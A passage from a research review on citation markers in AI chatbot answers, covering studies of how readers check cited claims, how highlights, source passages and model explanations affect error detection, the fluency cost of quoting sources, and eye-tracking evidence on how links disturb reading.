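The results are consistent with that reply but don't establish it. Calculated from the published test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 7.55 and 7.73 runs from about −0.6 to +0.2. This range includes the 0.13-point advantage estimated from the coefficients for random citations in general, so some of that advantage may have remained even after people looked at the citations.

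The participants also chose which answers to check. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's argument that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On that view, people checked the answers they already doubted and would have rated low anyway. To separate the effect of checking from that of prior doubt, the researchers would have had to tell some randomly chosen participants to check.

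Checking was also unusually easy in this experiment because people only had to move the cursor over a citation number to see the web address, without opening or reading the page. Of the people who saw five citations per answer, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Extra citations may encourage some checking even though they don't increase trust, or people may have moved the cursor over more numbers by accident.

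Readers can spot a random link from its address alone, as when a claim about the Moon links to a mortgage site. They could not tell from the address that a page on the right topic lacks the cited fact. Neither Ding nor Li and Aral tested what happens to trust when people read such a page and notice that the fact is missing.

Ding and colleagues found that people who discovered an irrelevant link did not trust the chatbot significantly less afterwards. The researchers had expected a drop, and tested for it by comparing each person's ratings for the three answers before a check with those for the three after it.

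## Which forms of marker make checking faster and more accurate?

When a citation leads to a page on the right topic, the reader still has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the AI's sentence. Some forms of marker reduce that work. Researchers have measured how much they help by timing how long people take to judge an answer and counting how many of the wrong answers people catch.

A form of marker can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and overall accuracy may not reveal it. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, then

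overall accuracy = (1 − *w*) × (share of right answers accepted) + *w* × (share of wrong answers caught)

When one answer in ten is wrong, a person who accepts every answer at a glance scores 90% but catches no errors. A high catch rate is impressive only if people still accept most of the right answers, because rejecting everything would also catch every error.

### Pointers into a table

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, developed a marker for text based on structured data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. Instead of writing a value, the model writes a pointer to the cell that holds it. A program then fills in the value, turning the first line below into the second (the score is invented):

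```
The team from {{visitor.city}} scored {{visitor.points}} points.
The team from Portland scored 110 points.
```

When the reader moves the cursor over "110", a label shows which cell it came from. The model can't misquote the score, because the program copies it from the table. Pointers also work for simple sums. The model can add the scores of the first two quarters to get the half-time score, and the label then leads to both quarter scores.

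The model can still point to the wrong cell or put false words around a correct value, for example by writing that Portland won a game it lost. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the pointers in summaries of 20 games and found more than 99% of them correct. They also tried a simple program that searched the finished text for values from the table, but it got only 35% to 46% right because basketball tables are full of repeated small numbers. A "12" in the text could be one player's points or another's rebounds.

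Sixty participants each checked four game summaries against the table, two with labels and two without. About half of the summaries contained a planted error, made by replacing one pointer with another whose value differed by at most two, so that a player might have 9 rebounds instead of 8. Participants decided 20% faster with the labels but caught errors equally often with and without them.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues find this unsurprising, since labels don't change whether the text is correct. But a swapped pointer should also have produced a label naming the wrong cell, which an attentive reader could have noticed. The study may have been too small to show a benefit. Participants judged only about 60 flawed summaries in each condition, so even a difference of 15 percentage points could have been due to chance.

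### Highlighted facts

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar approach on questions that already contain the facts needed to answer them. The title stands for "highlighted chain of thought", where a chain of thought is an answer that a model works out step by step. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes its answer, using the same tags wherever it uses those facts, and a program displays matching tags in matching colours.

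Suppose the question is how many balls 24 children need if they form teams of 4 and each team needs 3 balls. The answer is that 24 ÷ 4 gives 6 teams, which need 6 × 3 = 18 balls. The 24, the 4 and the 3 would each be the same colour in the answer as in the question, so the reader could see at once where each came from.

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 students to judge ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer. The questions tested arithmetic and reading comprehension, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the answers with highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

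| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made wrong answers more convincing. Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. They also accepted more of the right answers, but the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 51 points to 39. Students were therefore worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more inclined to accept answers in general. Judging by the spread of individual scores, the increase in wrong answers accepted is probably real, but the increase in right answers accepted could easily be chance.

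Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are right much more often than they were in this test. By the formula above, that holds as long as fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. With 100 wrong answers in 1,000, highlights would reduce the number of right answers that people reject from 191 to 140, but they would raise the number of errors that people accept from 28 to 45. That could be a good trade for homework and a terrible one for drug doses. (The tags also made the models themselves slightly more accurate, by two to three points on most kinds of task, so there would be a few less errors to catch.)

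A likely reason for the drop is that a highlight shows where a fact came from but not whether the model used it properly. If the model had added 6 and 3 instead of multiplying them in the answer about the balls, the colours would still have matched. Students in a hurry may have checked the colours and skipped the arithmetic.

Highlights can also point people to the wrong part of a text. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Ramírez, Baez and colleagues, 2019), paid online workers sorted texts, for instance by deciding whether a paper's abstract described technology for online social interaction. The researchers varied how many of the texts had useful highlights. Good highlights cut decision time by up to 44% but did not significantly improve accuracy, and poor highlights could lower accuracy.

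Highlights did the most damage when they suggested the wrong decision. Ramírez and colleagues scored the workers' combined decisions from 0 to 1, taking off points for missing relevant papers and for including irrelevant ones. On abstracts with misleading highlights, the score was between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on how many of the other texts had useful highlights. Without any highlights, it was 0.72. The comparison is rough because the abstracts with misleading highlights may already have been harder.

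Markers that signal doubt may work better than markers that reassure. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) flagged AI-suggested edits that added new information to a document and offered searches to check that information. As a result, people accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits.

### Passages or explanations

A system can show the reader evidence from the source instead of marking the text, or it can have a model read the source and explain whether the claim holds. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these options using that year's ChatGPT. Eighty participants, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether claims were true or false. The claims were hard because they came from a game in which people write statements to fool one another. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet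 has more than 13 moons.

Participants who saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia judged 73% of claims correctly and took 2.5 minutes per claim. Those who saw a short explanation by ChatGPT got 74% right in one minute. On those figures the explanation looks clearly better, but 22% of the explanations had reached the wrong verdict, and the picture changes when those claims are separated out:

| What participants saw | Correct judgments where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct judgments where it was wrong |
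|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| Two explanations, one for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw no evidence. Some participants wrote that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages. Most participants who overruled a wrong explanation had noticed that it contradicted itself. For instance, one explanation rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then stated that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, which is in New York. Newer models contradict themselves less often, so readers get this clue less often.

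The group that saw both an explanation and the passages was most like readers of today's cited answers, because the explanation cited the passages beside it. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the group with the passages alone, so they evidently read them. Yet when the explanation was wrong, only 43% of their judgments were correct, against 54% with the passages alone. With 16 people per group, that difference could be chance, but there is no sign that adding a cited explanation helped people catch its errors.

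### The claim beside its evidence

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a larger and more recent version of this comparison. A model had filled in a table of facts about three news articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 of these answers, and on average 30% were wrong. The wrong answers were plausible, such as Alberta in place of Scotland. Clicking a button beside an answer opened a side panel containing either the whole article, the three paragraphs that shared the most important words with the answer, or an explanation written by a model.

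| | Whole article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

The last two rows are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. In the explanation group, people accepted 86.5% of answers and judged 80.8% correctly. Suppose they saw 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and accepted *c* of the wrong ones. They also accepted 865 − *c* right answers and rejected 300 − *c* wrong ones. These add up to 808 correct judgments, so *c* is about 178, or 60% of the wrong answers.

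Compared with passages, explanations saved people another eight seconds but halved the share of errors they caught. That drop is far too large to be due to chance, though chance could explain the small difference in overall accuracy between the groups.

Participants checked answers 13 seconds faster with passages than with the whole article. They also seem to have caught more of the wrong answers, but probably because passages made them more suspicious, since they rejected more of the right answers too. In both groups, the acceptance rate was about 65 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. So passages made checking faster without making people noticeably better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

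The test put explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes explained why an answer was incorrect instead. Participants, however, had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. They therefore believed they were getting a second opinion, when the explanations mostly defended the answer. A program that really tried to find errors would presumably have misled them less. But a chatbot that explains its own answer is often defending it too, without any notice to the reader on the screen.

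All these people were checking, because the researchers left out articles for which a participant had hardly opened the panel. Outside a paid experiment, an explanation may also affect whether people look at the evidence at all. *Show me the evidence (2026)* tested this by giving non-experts a claim, an AI verdict and two pieces of evidence that they could click to open. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment, people relied on the evidence throughout but used it less often when they also had a model-written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. That is sensible, but it doesn't protect them from an explanation that is wrong and reads well.

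*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that placing a text beside its source helped people catch errors. The source was a school maths problem, and the text was a model's solution. One group of students read the solution as ordinary text below the problem. Three other groups saw the problem and a summary of its facts on the left and the solution on the right, with each quantity in the same colour on both sides. Depending on the group, the solution appeared as short steps, lines of simplified computer code or a diagram, and students could move through it with buttons.

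In a test, 125 students judged solutions correctly 73.5% of the time with ordinary text and 80.6% to 85.6% of the time with the new displays, scoring highest with the diagram. They were also five to seven seconds faster per solution with the new displays, against an average of 65 seconds, but that difference could be due to chance.

Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who always clicked "incorrect" would have scored 90% and beaten every group. But students also had to name the faulty step, which is much harder to guess. They found it 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 79.3% to 85.2% of the time with the new displays. This is good evidence that the displays help people find errors. Each student saw only one correct solution, however, so the experiment can't show whether the displays also make people reject good answers.

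Matching colours went with more errors caught in Zhou's study and fewer in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Zhou's students had no time limit and had to find the faulty step, so they couldn't stop once the colours matched. Nguyen's students had two minutes and only had to answer yes or no. The improvement in Zhou's study may also have come from the displays' layout or shorter steps rather than the colours.

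### Which properties help

The best-supported way to make a marker easier to check is to have it point to a passage instead of a whole document. Passages saved 13 seconds in a study by Irons and colleagues. The study displayed passages and whole documents in the same panel, so the saving can't come from avoiding the need to open another page. The peer reviewers in Fang's study also reported finding the right spot in a source as their second most common obstacle, after lack of time. The saving should be larger for a forty-page paper than for a short news article.

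None of these experiments compared a side panel with an ordinary link, so there is less direct evidence that showing the passage on the same page helps. The closest evidence comes from Torroba Hennigen's labels, which saved time even for people who already had the table. Rates of checking also suggest a benefit, since Ding's participants hovered over citations far more often than people in Pew's browsing records clicked links. But the two groups were in different situations, so the convenience of hovering may account for only part of the difference.

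With only a side panel, readers still have to compare the answer with its sources themselves. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that Google's NotebookLM shows sources next to its answers but leaves people to connect each statement with evidence scattered over several documents.

Keeping the source's own words speeds up checking, since Worledge and colleagues found that people take longer to verify text the further it departs from its source's wording. It is less clear whether it also helps people catch errors. Passages beat explanations in both comparisons, but the explanations not only reworded the source but also usually argued for a verdict. People who read Si's pairs of opposing explanations, which were also reworded, did about as well as people with passages when ChatGPT's single verdict was wrong (56% and 54%). This suggests that the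 one-sided verdict did more harm than the rewording. The source's own words are still safer, because a paraphrase may contain a new mistake.

A passage also needs the name of its source. *Show me the evidence* left the names out by design, and participants tried to guess from the text how reliable each source was.

Passages work less well for answers that draw on a whole document. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the type of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy on simple facts, such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, people were most accurate with the whole article, although its advantage over passages could be due to chance. They also accepted fewer of these answers when they had only passages, perhaps because three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm every item in, for example, a list of threats to a species. Linking each passage to its place in the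 full document would let people read further, but Irons and colleagues couldn't test that combination because they gave each participant only one kind of evidence.

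## What does wording tied to sources cost in fluency and usefulness?

An answer that keeps its sources' wording is quicker to check, but the writer has less freedom to reorganise, simplify or shorten it. It may read like pieces of other texts put together, and it may not actually answer the question. Liu and colleagues found signs of these problems in commercial search engines in 2023. A year later, Worledge and colleagues tested for them more directly by having a model write the same answers with different amounts of rewording.

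### Four search engines

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, including old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained raters judged the citations. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that each answer was "fluent and cohesive" and that it was helpful and informative. The second rating measures perceived utility, or how well readers think an answer serves their question, whether or not it is correct. The researchers then compared the wording of supported sentences with the passages behind them using BLEU, an overlap score from 0 to 100.

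| Engine | Precision | Coverage | Overlap with source | Fluency | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 | 4.59 | 4.62 |

Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest ratings, and YouChat had the reverse. Citation precision and perceived utility had a correlation of −0.96, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. Precision also rose with the overlap between the wording of answers and their sources (correlation 0.80). Liu's team suspects that copying explains both results. A copied sentence almost always matches its source, but it may have little to do with the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological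 evolution.

These correlations are based on only four engines. If two normally distributed measures are unrelated, the chance that four items show a correlation at least as strong as *r*, in either direction, is 1 − |*r*|, which is 4% for the −0.96 and 20% for the 0.80. Without Bing Chat, the 0.80 correlation falls to about −0.4. The engines also differed in their models and search systems, as well as in how much they copied.

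The trade-off, if real, was small. The most useful engine scored 0.28 points higher than the least useful, Bing Chat, which scored 4.34 out of 5. Coverage didn't follow the same pattern, since Perplexity had the highest coverage and the second-highest utility. An engine could evidently support most of its sentences and still be useful to readers.

### Five grades of rewording

Worledge and colleagues removed most of the differences between systems by having one model, GPT-4, write several versions of each answer from the same passages. The versions range from extractive text, which reuses the words of its sources, to abstractive text, which rewords, condenses and combines those sources. The table defines five grades and applies them to the Cool Cosmos page about Ganymede. In the definitions, *u* is a sentence and *Q* is the set of passages cited for it. The sign ⇔ means both sides contain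 the same information, and ⇒ means the passages contain everything in the sentence and possibly more.

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | *u* is a copied passage | A block of about 1,000 characters from the page |
| Quoted | Word-for-word quotations with a few linking words | Ganymede "has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)" and is "larger than" Mercury. |
| Paraphrased | New words, same information (*Q* ⇔ *u*) | Ganymede measures 3,270 miles (5,268 km) across and is bigger than Mercury. |
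| Condensed | May drop details and draw conclusions, but adds no claims (*Q* ⇒ *u*) | Ganymede is 5,268 km wide. |
| Free | May add claims that have no citation | Ganymede, which Galileo discovered in 1610, is 5,268 km wide. |

(The paper's names for the last two are "entailed" and "abstractive".)

GPT-4 wrote the quoted version first. The researchers had it try ten times and kept the attempt with the fewest unquoted words. On average, quotations made up 82% of the resulting text. GPT-4 then turned this version into the paraphrased, condensed and free ones. For comparison, the researchers added two systems that didn't start from the quotations. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and Google's Vertex software looked for supporting passages afterwards. The other was the Gemini app with its "Double-check response" feature.

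The 480 questions came from four sets: ordinary Google searches, Google searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining several facts, and health questions. Thirty-one paid raters scored the answers from 1 to 3 for fluency and for perceived utility. Misprints, incoherent sentences and abrupt transitions lowered the fluency score. An answer scored well on utility if it addressed the question concisely and in a suitable style.

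The researchers removed the citation markers before these ratings, so the scores reflect the wording of the answers, not visual clutter. The raters then saw the citations next to the source passages, with the cited words highlighted. A timer recorded the time to verify, which is how long a rater took to decide whether the cited source supported a sentence.

### What the ratings and the timer showed

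Fluency and perceived utility rose as the wording moved away from the sources. Worledge's team reports the largest gain in utility, about 200%, from the extracts to the answers GPT-4 wrote from memory. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average can triple only if every extract scores 1 and every answer from memory scores 3, so the percentage presumably comes from a rescaled score. If a rating of 1 counts as zero, for example, a rise from 1.5 to 2.5 is a gain of 200%. The extracts were raw blocks of web text, averaging 236 words in total, so the comparison is closer to one between search results and a chatbot than one between two ways of writing an answer.

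Quoted answers did much better than the extracts. About three quarters of the quoted answers in the sample that the researchers examined for failures received the top score for utility.

The support for each version looks like this, calculated from the published counts of sentences that lacked full support:

| Version | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences with full support |
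|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Condensed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Free | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4 from memory, cited afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 1.00 | 17% |

Raters scored Gemini's answers about as fluent and useful as the condensed ones, although far fewer of Gemini's sentences were fully supported. The raters couldn't have known this when they scored utility, because they hadn't yet seen any sources, and a user who reads an answer without opening its sources can't know it either.

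As the wording moved further from the sources, gaps in support also became harder to notice. In quoted answers, 68% of the sentences that lacked full support had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In condensed answers, 67% of such sentences had an accurate citation that supported only part of the claim.

Turning quotations into paraphrases also raised the time needed to verify a sentence by more than 40%. Sentences in answers whose citations were added afterwards took up to three times as long as quoted ones, but they had far more citations to read, so wording isn't the only reason for that increase. The 40% is a better estimate of how much time rewording alone adds, because the paraphrases were supposed to contain the same information as the quotations and had only slightly more citations. The increase remained when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences, so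 the raters weren't just spending longer on faulty ones.

But the raters were told in their instructions that every quotation matched its source exactly, so they only had to check that it wasn't taken out of context. Most readers don't have that assurance. Someone using a chatbot can skip comparing a quotation with its source only if a program has already compared them.

The timer measured each sentence separately, and a condensed answer has fewer sentences. For whole answers, checking the condensed and free versions took about as long as checking the quoted ones, or longer. These whole-answer results are noisier and include only answers in which every sentence had a citation. Still, someone who checks a whole answer may lose less time to condensing than the single-sentence times suggest.

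### The same answer in three versions

One question in the study asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. These are three of the answers, shortened and lightly edited:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Quoted | "La Vuelta de Martín Fierro is a 1974 Argentine film directed by Enrique Dawi." "Dawi … was an Argentine film director …" "Joy Division is a 2006 … film directed by Reg Traviss." "Traviss … is a British film director and writer." |
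| Paraphrased | *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro*, a film from Argentina, was directed by Enrique Dawi. Dawi was recognized for his contributions to Argentine cinema. On the other hand, *Joy Division* was helmed by Reg Traviss. Traviss is known for his work in the British film industry. |
| Condensed | No, the Argentine Enrique Dawi directed *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro*, while the British filmmaker Reg Traviss directed *Joy Division*. |

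The quoted version is visibly four separate pieces. It repeats each director's name, does not connect the two films, and ends without a yes or no. But it is very easy to check, because each piece appears word for word in one source.

The paraphrase reads more like continuous prose, mainly because of "On the other hand". But the full version, at about 85 words, is much longer than the quoted one and still doesn't answer the question. It also drops the directors' nationalities, which the question depends on. The sources describe Dawi as an Argentine director and Traviss as a British one, while the paraphrase mentions only their work in Argentine and British film, which a foreigner could also have done. By the paper's definition, a paraphrase shouldn't drop information, but a reader would have to compare the sentences closely to notice that this one does.

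The condensed version answers in a single sentence that doesn't look pieced together. To check it, a reader has to match it against several passages and draw the conclusion again. The original cites three of the four quotations but omits the one that calls Dawi Argentine. The first quotation, which it cites, calls only the film Argentine, and a reader in a hurry could easily take that as proof of the director's nationality.

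### Why readers found quoted answers less useful

Awkwardly inserted quotations seem to be the smaller part of the problem, because paraphrasing usually fixes them. When a quoted answer fell short of the top score for fluency, its paraphrased version received the top score 91% of the time. Most of these quoted answers had a quotation that didn't fit the sentence around it. One explained that there would be no next film in a series because "Ascendent, but the film never saw the light of day".

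For answers that fell short on utility, paraphrasing produced a top score only 65% of the time, while condensing did so 90% of the time. The reasons depended on the type of question:

- For health questions, 80% of the less useful quoted answers were too long. One question asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, and the reply included quotations on how to prick a finger and use a test strip.
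- For questions that combine several facts, 62.5% were too long and 52.5% gave the facts without the conclusion, like the answer about the two films.
- For third-grade explanations, 72% had an unsuitable style. An answer about the Episcopal Church quoted the words "bicameral" and "synodical".

A better model could probably fix some of these failures while still quoting, by choosing shorter quotations and fitting them into its sentences. But no model can quote the word "synodical" and make it suitable for a third-grader. Adding a conclusion is easier, because the quoted answer about the films needs only an opening sentence such as "No, one director was Argentine and the other is British." Worledge and colleagues suggest this kind of mixture, with quotations for the claims that matter most and looser wording for the rest.

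Some of the extra utility of free answers also comes from claims that no source supports. For a question about who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the quoted version included only that "she" had a recurring role in it. The free version correctly named Elaine Stritch. But raters judged utility without checking facts, so they might have rated a wrong name just as useful.

### How much of the trade-off comes from the method

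Every version that GPT-4 wrote from preselected quotations had a citation precision between 95% and 100%, even when the wording no longer resembled the sources. Precision was significantly lower for Gemini and for answers whose citations were added afterwards. In both cases, most of the wrong citations pointed to passages that only shared keywords with the sentence. For a sentence about why people use plain English, for example, Vertex cited a page of punctuation advice from an international standards body.

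Coverage also depended more on the method than on the wording. It was 90% in the quoted answers, 76% in the free ones, and 43% in the answers cited afterwards. The last two kinds both let the model choose its own wording and add its own claims, yet their coverage differed by 33 points, compared with 14 points between the quoted and free answers.

In the human ratings by Slobodkin and colleagues, source-first generation cost little or nothing in quality compared with citing whole documents while writing:

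| | Long answers, cited while writing | Long answers, source-first | Summaries, cited while writing | Summaries, source-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (out of 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.7 | 4.5 | – | – |
| Sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Time to verify | 59 seconds | 35 seconds | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |

Readers therefore checked the source-first text in about half the time, and the only sign of lower quality was a 0.2-point drop in helpfulness on long answers. The summaries were less well supported, partly because the model added details from just outside the passages it had selected. Of the 109 sentences that were not fully supported, about 42% were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in the next one. A reader who opened the full document at the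 right place would usually have found them.

Automatic scores comparing source-first text with ordinary generation are mixed. In *LAQuer* (2025), source-first text scored higher on three measures of similarity to reference answers but lower on a fourth, which is more sensitive to meaning than to shared words.

A system that writes only from selected passages also cannot answer when its search fails. In the experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the source-first versions left 44 of 300 questions unanswered when the system had to find its own sources, mostly because the search had found nothing suitable. GPT-4, answering from memory, declined only 4, and Gemini declined 13. When the researchers supplied sources known to contain the answer, the source-first versions answered all 300 questions, while the other two systems declined 28 and 42. Better search could therefore greatly reduce the number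 of questions that source-first systems leave unanswered. For health questions, giving no answer may also be better than giving a fluent but unsupported one.

### Results from newer systems

Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest recent test of exact quotation in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They had aircraft maintenance in mind, where mechanics must follow the approved manual exactly. Their model writes freely until it produces an opening bracket. Until the model closes the bracket, a program blocks every word fragment that wouldn't continue a passage in the sources, so the bracketed text is an exact quotation.

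Without the program, between 13% and 36% of the quotations from three small open models didn't appear word for word in the sources, depending on the model and averaged over four sets of questions. With the program, the figure was at most 1.5%. Quotation marks from an ordinary model are thus a poor guarantee that the quoted words are in the source, and the time Worledge's raters saved on quoted text depends on a check like this one.

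The restriction hardly changed the quality of the text by automatic measures. ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely the wording follows a reference answer, changed by at most about 0.01 on average. On medical questions with freely worded reference answers, where exact quotation should hurt most, it fell by 0.006 to 0.034. A program that only copied passages averaged 0.24, against 0.44 to 0.46 for the others, but it didn't write sentences. No people rated these answers, and two of the four sets had reference answers that contained bracketed quotations, which favours this style. The restriction also made writing take about twice as long.

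*BLooP* (2026) does include human ratings. Its method nudges a model towards pairs of words that occur in the text it is summarising. The summaries copied more and used half as many of the new words that the human-written summaries contained, yet raters found them just as readable and more faithful to the source. However, summarising one news article is an easy case because all the copied phrases come from the same writer, whereas an answer drawn from several pages has to join different styles.

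How much citations help also depends on the type of question. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), forcing models to cite in a fixed structure produced more and better citations, but citing evidence helped more with short, verifiable answers than with long, free-form ones. Training a model to cite can also make it less accurate. In *C²-Cite* (2026), a model trained on answers with citations gave correct answers less often than one trained on the same answers without them. The paper suggests that learning to produce the markers disrupts the model's normal writing, and proposes a training method that largely avoids the loss of accuracy.

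None of these newer studies repeats the comparison of the five grades using both human raters and a current leading model. The trade-off in readers' ratings is therefore best documented for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The loss in fluency has probably shrunk since then.

### Whether readers notice the joins

None of these studies asked readers whether an answer seemed pieced together from other texts. Worledge and colleagues' fluency scale comes close because it included abrupt transitions, but it scored them together with misprints and incoherent sentences. Liu and colleagues describe some answers as "a stilted agglomeration of statements from various sources". These answers were to questions such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without Destiny's Child. No single page had the answer, and the engines listed related facts instead. Fluency on such questions averaged 4.36, compared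 with 4.48 overall.

Slobodkin and colleagues had a model write each sentence from its selected passages, once with the earlier sentences provided and once without. Of 113 sentences, about 30% fitted the surrounding text better when the model was given the earlier sentences. The improvement came mostly from references back to something already mentioned, such as "she" in place of a repeated name, and less often from connecting words such as "however". The model can make both changes without adding a claim, so a text can become much less disjointed and keep the same sources.

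Researchers could test directly whether an answer seems pieced together by giving readers two versions with the same facts and length, one with smooth transitions and one without, and asking whether each reads as a single text. They should also ask how much readers trust each version. Abrupt transitions might annoy readers but also help them, because they show where one source ends and the next begins. The condensed answer about the two films lacks these breaks, and a reader who enjoys its smoothness has less reason to wonder where Dawi's nationality came from.

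## How much do markers disturb reading, and which statements need one?

Worledge and colleagues removed the citation markers before asking people to rate the answers, so their fluency scores don't measure how much the markers disturb reading. A marker may catch readers' attention and slow them down, and they may also stop to decide whether to follow it. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from web links, which psychologists were studying long before chatbots began citing sources.

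In *The Shallows* (2010), Nicholas Carr argued against links because having to evaluate and navigate them leaves people less able to understand and remember what they read. Fitzsimmons, Jayes and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks*, object that he relied on research such as an experiment with a piece of literary fiction. The piece wasn't written for linked pages, so the links may have been unusually disruptive.

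Madrid, Van Oostendorp and Puerta Melguizo (2009), in *The effects of the number of links and navigation support*, summarise the argument of DeStefano and LeFevre's 2007 review, *Cognitive load in hypertext reading*. Links can use up working memory directly, because the reader has to decide whether to follow each one, or indirectly, when a link leads to a loosely related text and breaks the reader's train of thought. On this account, the harm comes from choosing and following links, so merely seeing them should do little harm.

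### Seeing a link

Eye-tracking experiments mostly support that view. Fitzsimmons, Weal and Drieghe (2019), in *The impact of hyperlinks on reading text*, first had 30 people read single sentences in which one word was sometimes coloured. Readers often skip short or predictable words, and they skipped this word 27% of the time when it was black but 14% when it was blue. When they did look at a blue word, their first look was no longer than at a black one. Pale grey words slowed them down because they were hard to see.

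In the second experiment, 36 people read sentences with no coloured words, one or three. They again skipped a single coloured word less often, and spent about 14 milliseconds longer on it in total. With three coloured words, neither effect was reliable. Fitzsimmons and colleagues suggest that readers stop treating colour as a sign of importance when there is a lot of it. That may be right, but they found no reliable difference when they compared one coloured word directly with three. The clearer result is that the extra reading time was small. With three coloured words in a short sentence, people spent 3 milliseconds longer on the measured word, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +16.

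The third experiment used edited Wikipedia pages with blue links that didn't open. A link on a common word made no difference to the 32 readers. A link on a rare word raised total reading time for that word from 297 to 320 milliseconds, and people reread the preceding text more often. They may have wondered why that word had a link. The 2020 experiments didn't find this extra rereading on static pages, though rereading was rare there.

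Links had a larger effect on people who were skimming. In the first of the 2020 experiments, 32 people read 20 pages carefully and then skimmed another 20. While skimming, they skipped about 65% of the unlinked words under study but only 50% of the linked ones. They also took longer to read rare linked words than common linked words, usually a sign that a reader is processing a word's meaning, but there was no such difference for unlinked words. Fitzsimmons and colleagues conclude that skimmers use links to find the important parts of a page.

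If skimmers use citations in the same way, markers also affect which parts of an answer people read. A system that puts five citation numbers after a trivial fact and none after the main caveat could draw people to the wrong sentence. But participants in these experiments didn't read AI answers, and a number after a claim may draw the eye to itself rather than the claim.

### Deciding whether to follow it

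In the second of the 2020 experiments, the links worked, and participants had to click one to reach each new page. Averaged over careful reading and skimming, the times were:

| | Linked word | Unlinked word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit to the word | 278 ms | 244 ms | 34 ms |
| All visits to the word | 513 ms | 277 ms | 236 ms |

About 200 of the 236 extra milliseconds therefore came from readers going back to the link. Fitzsimmons and colleagues attribute this mainly to people choosing where to go next, although they can't fully separate choosing from ordinary rereading. Choosing seems to add several times as much reading time as seeing the link, as DeStefano and LeFevre's account would predict.

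A quarter of a second per link is probably too high an estimate for AI answers, because readers can carry on without clicking a citation. At that rate, ten citations would add about two and a half seconds. Li and Aral's participants spent about six seconds longer on AI answers that had links, but that includes any time they spent trying the links.

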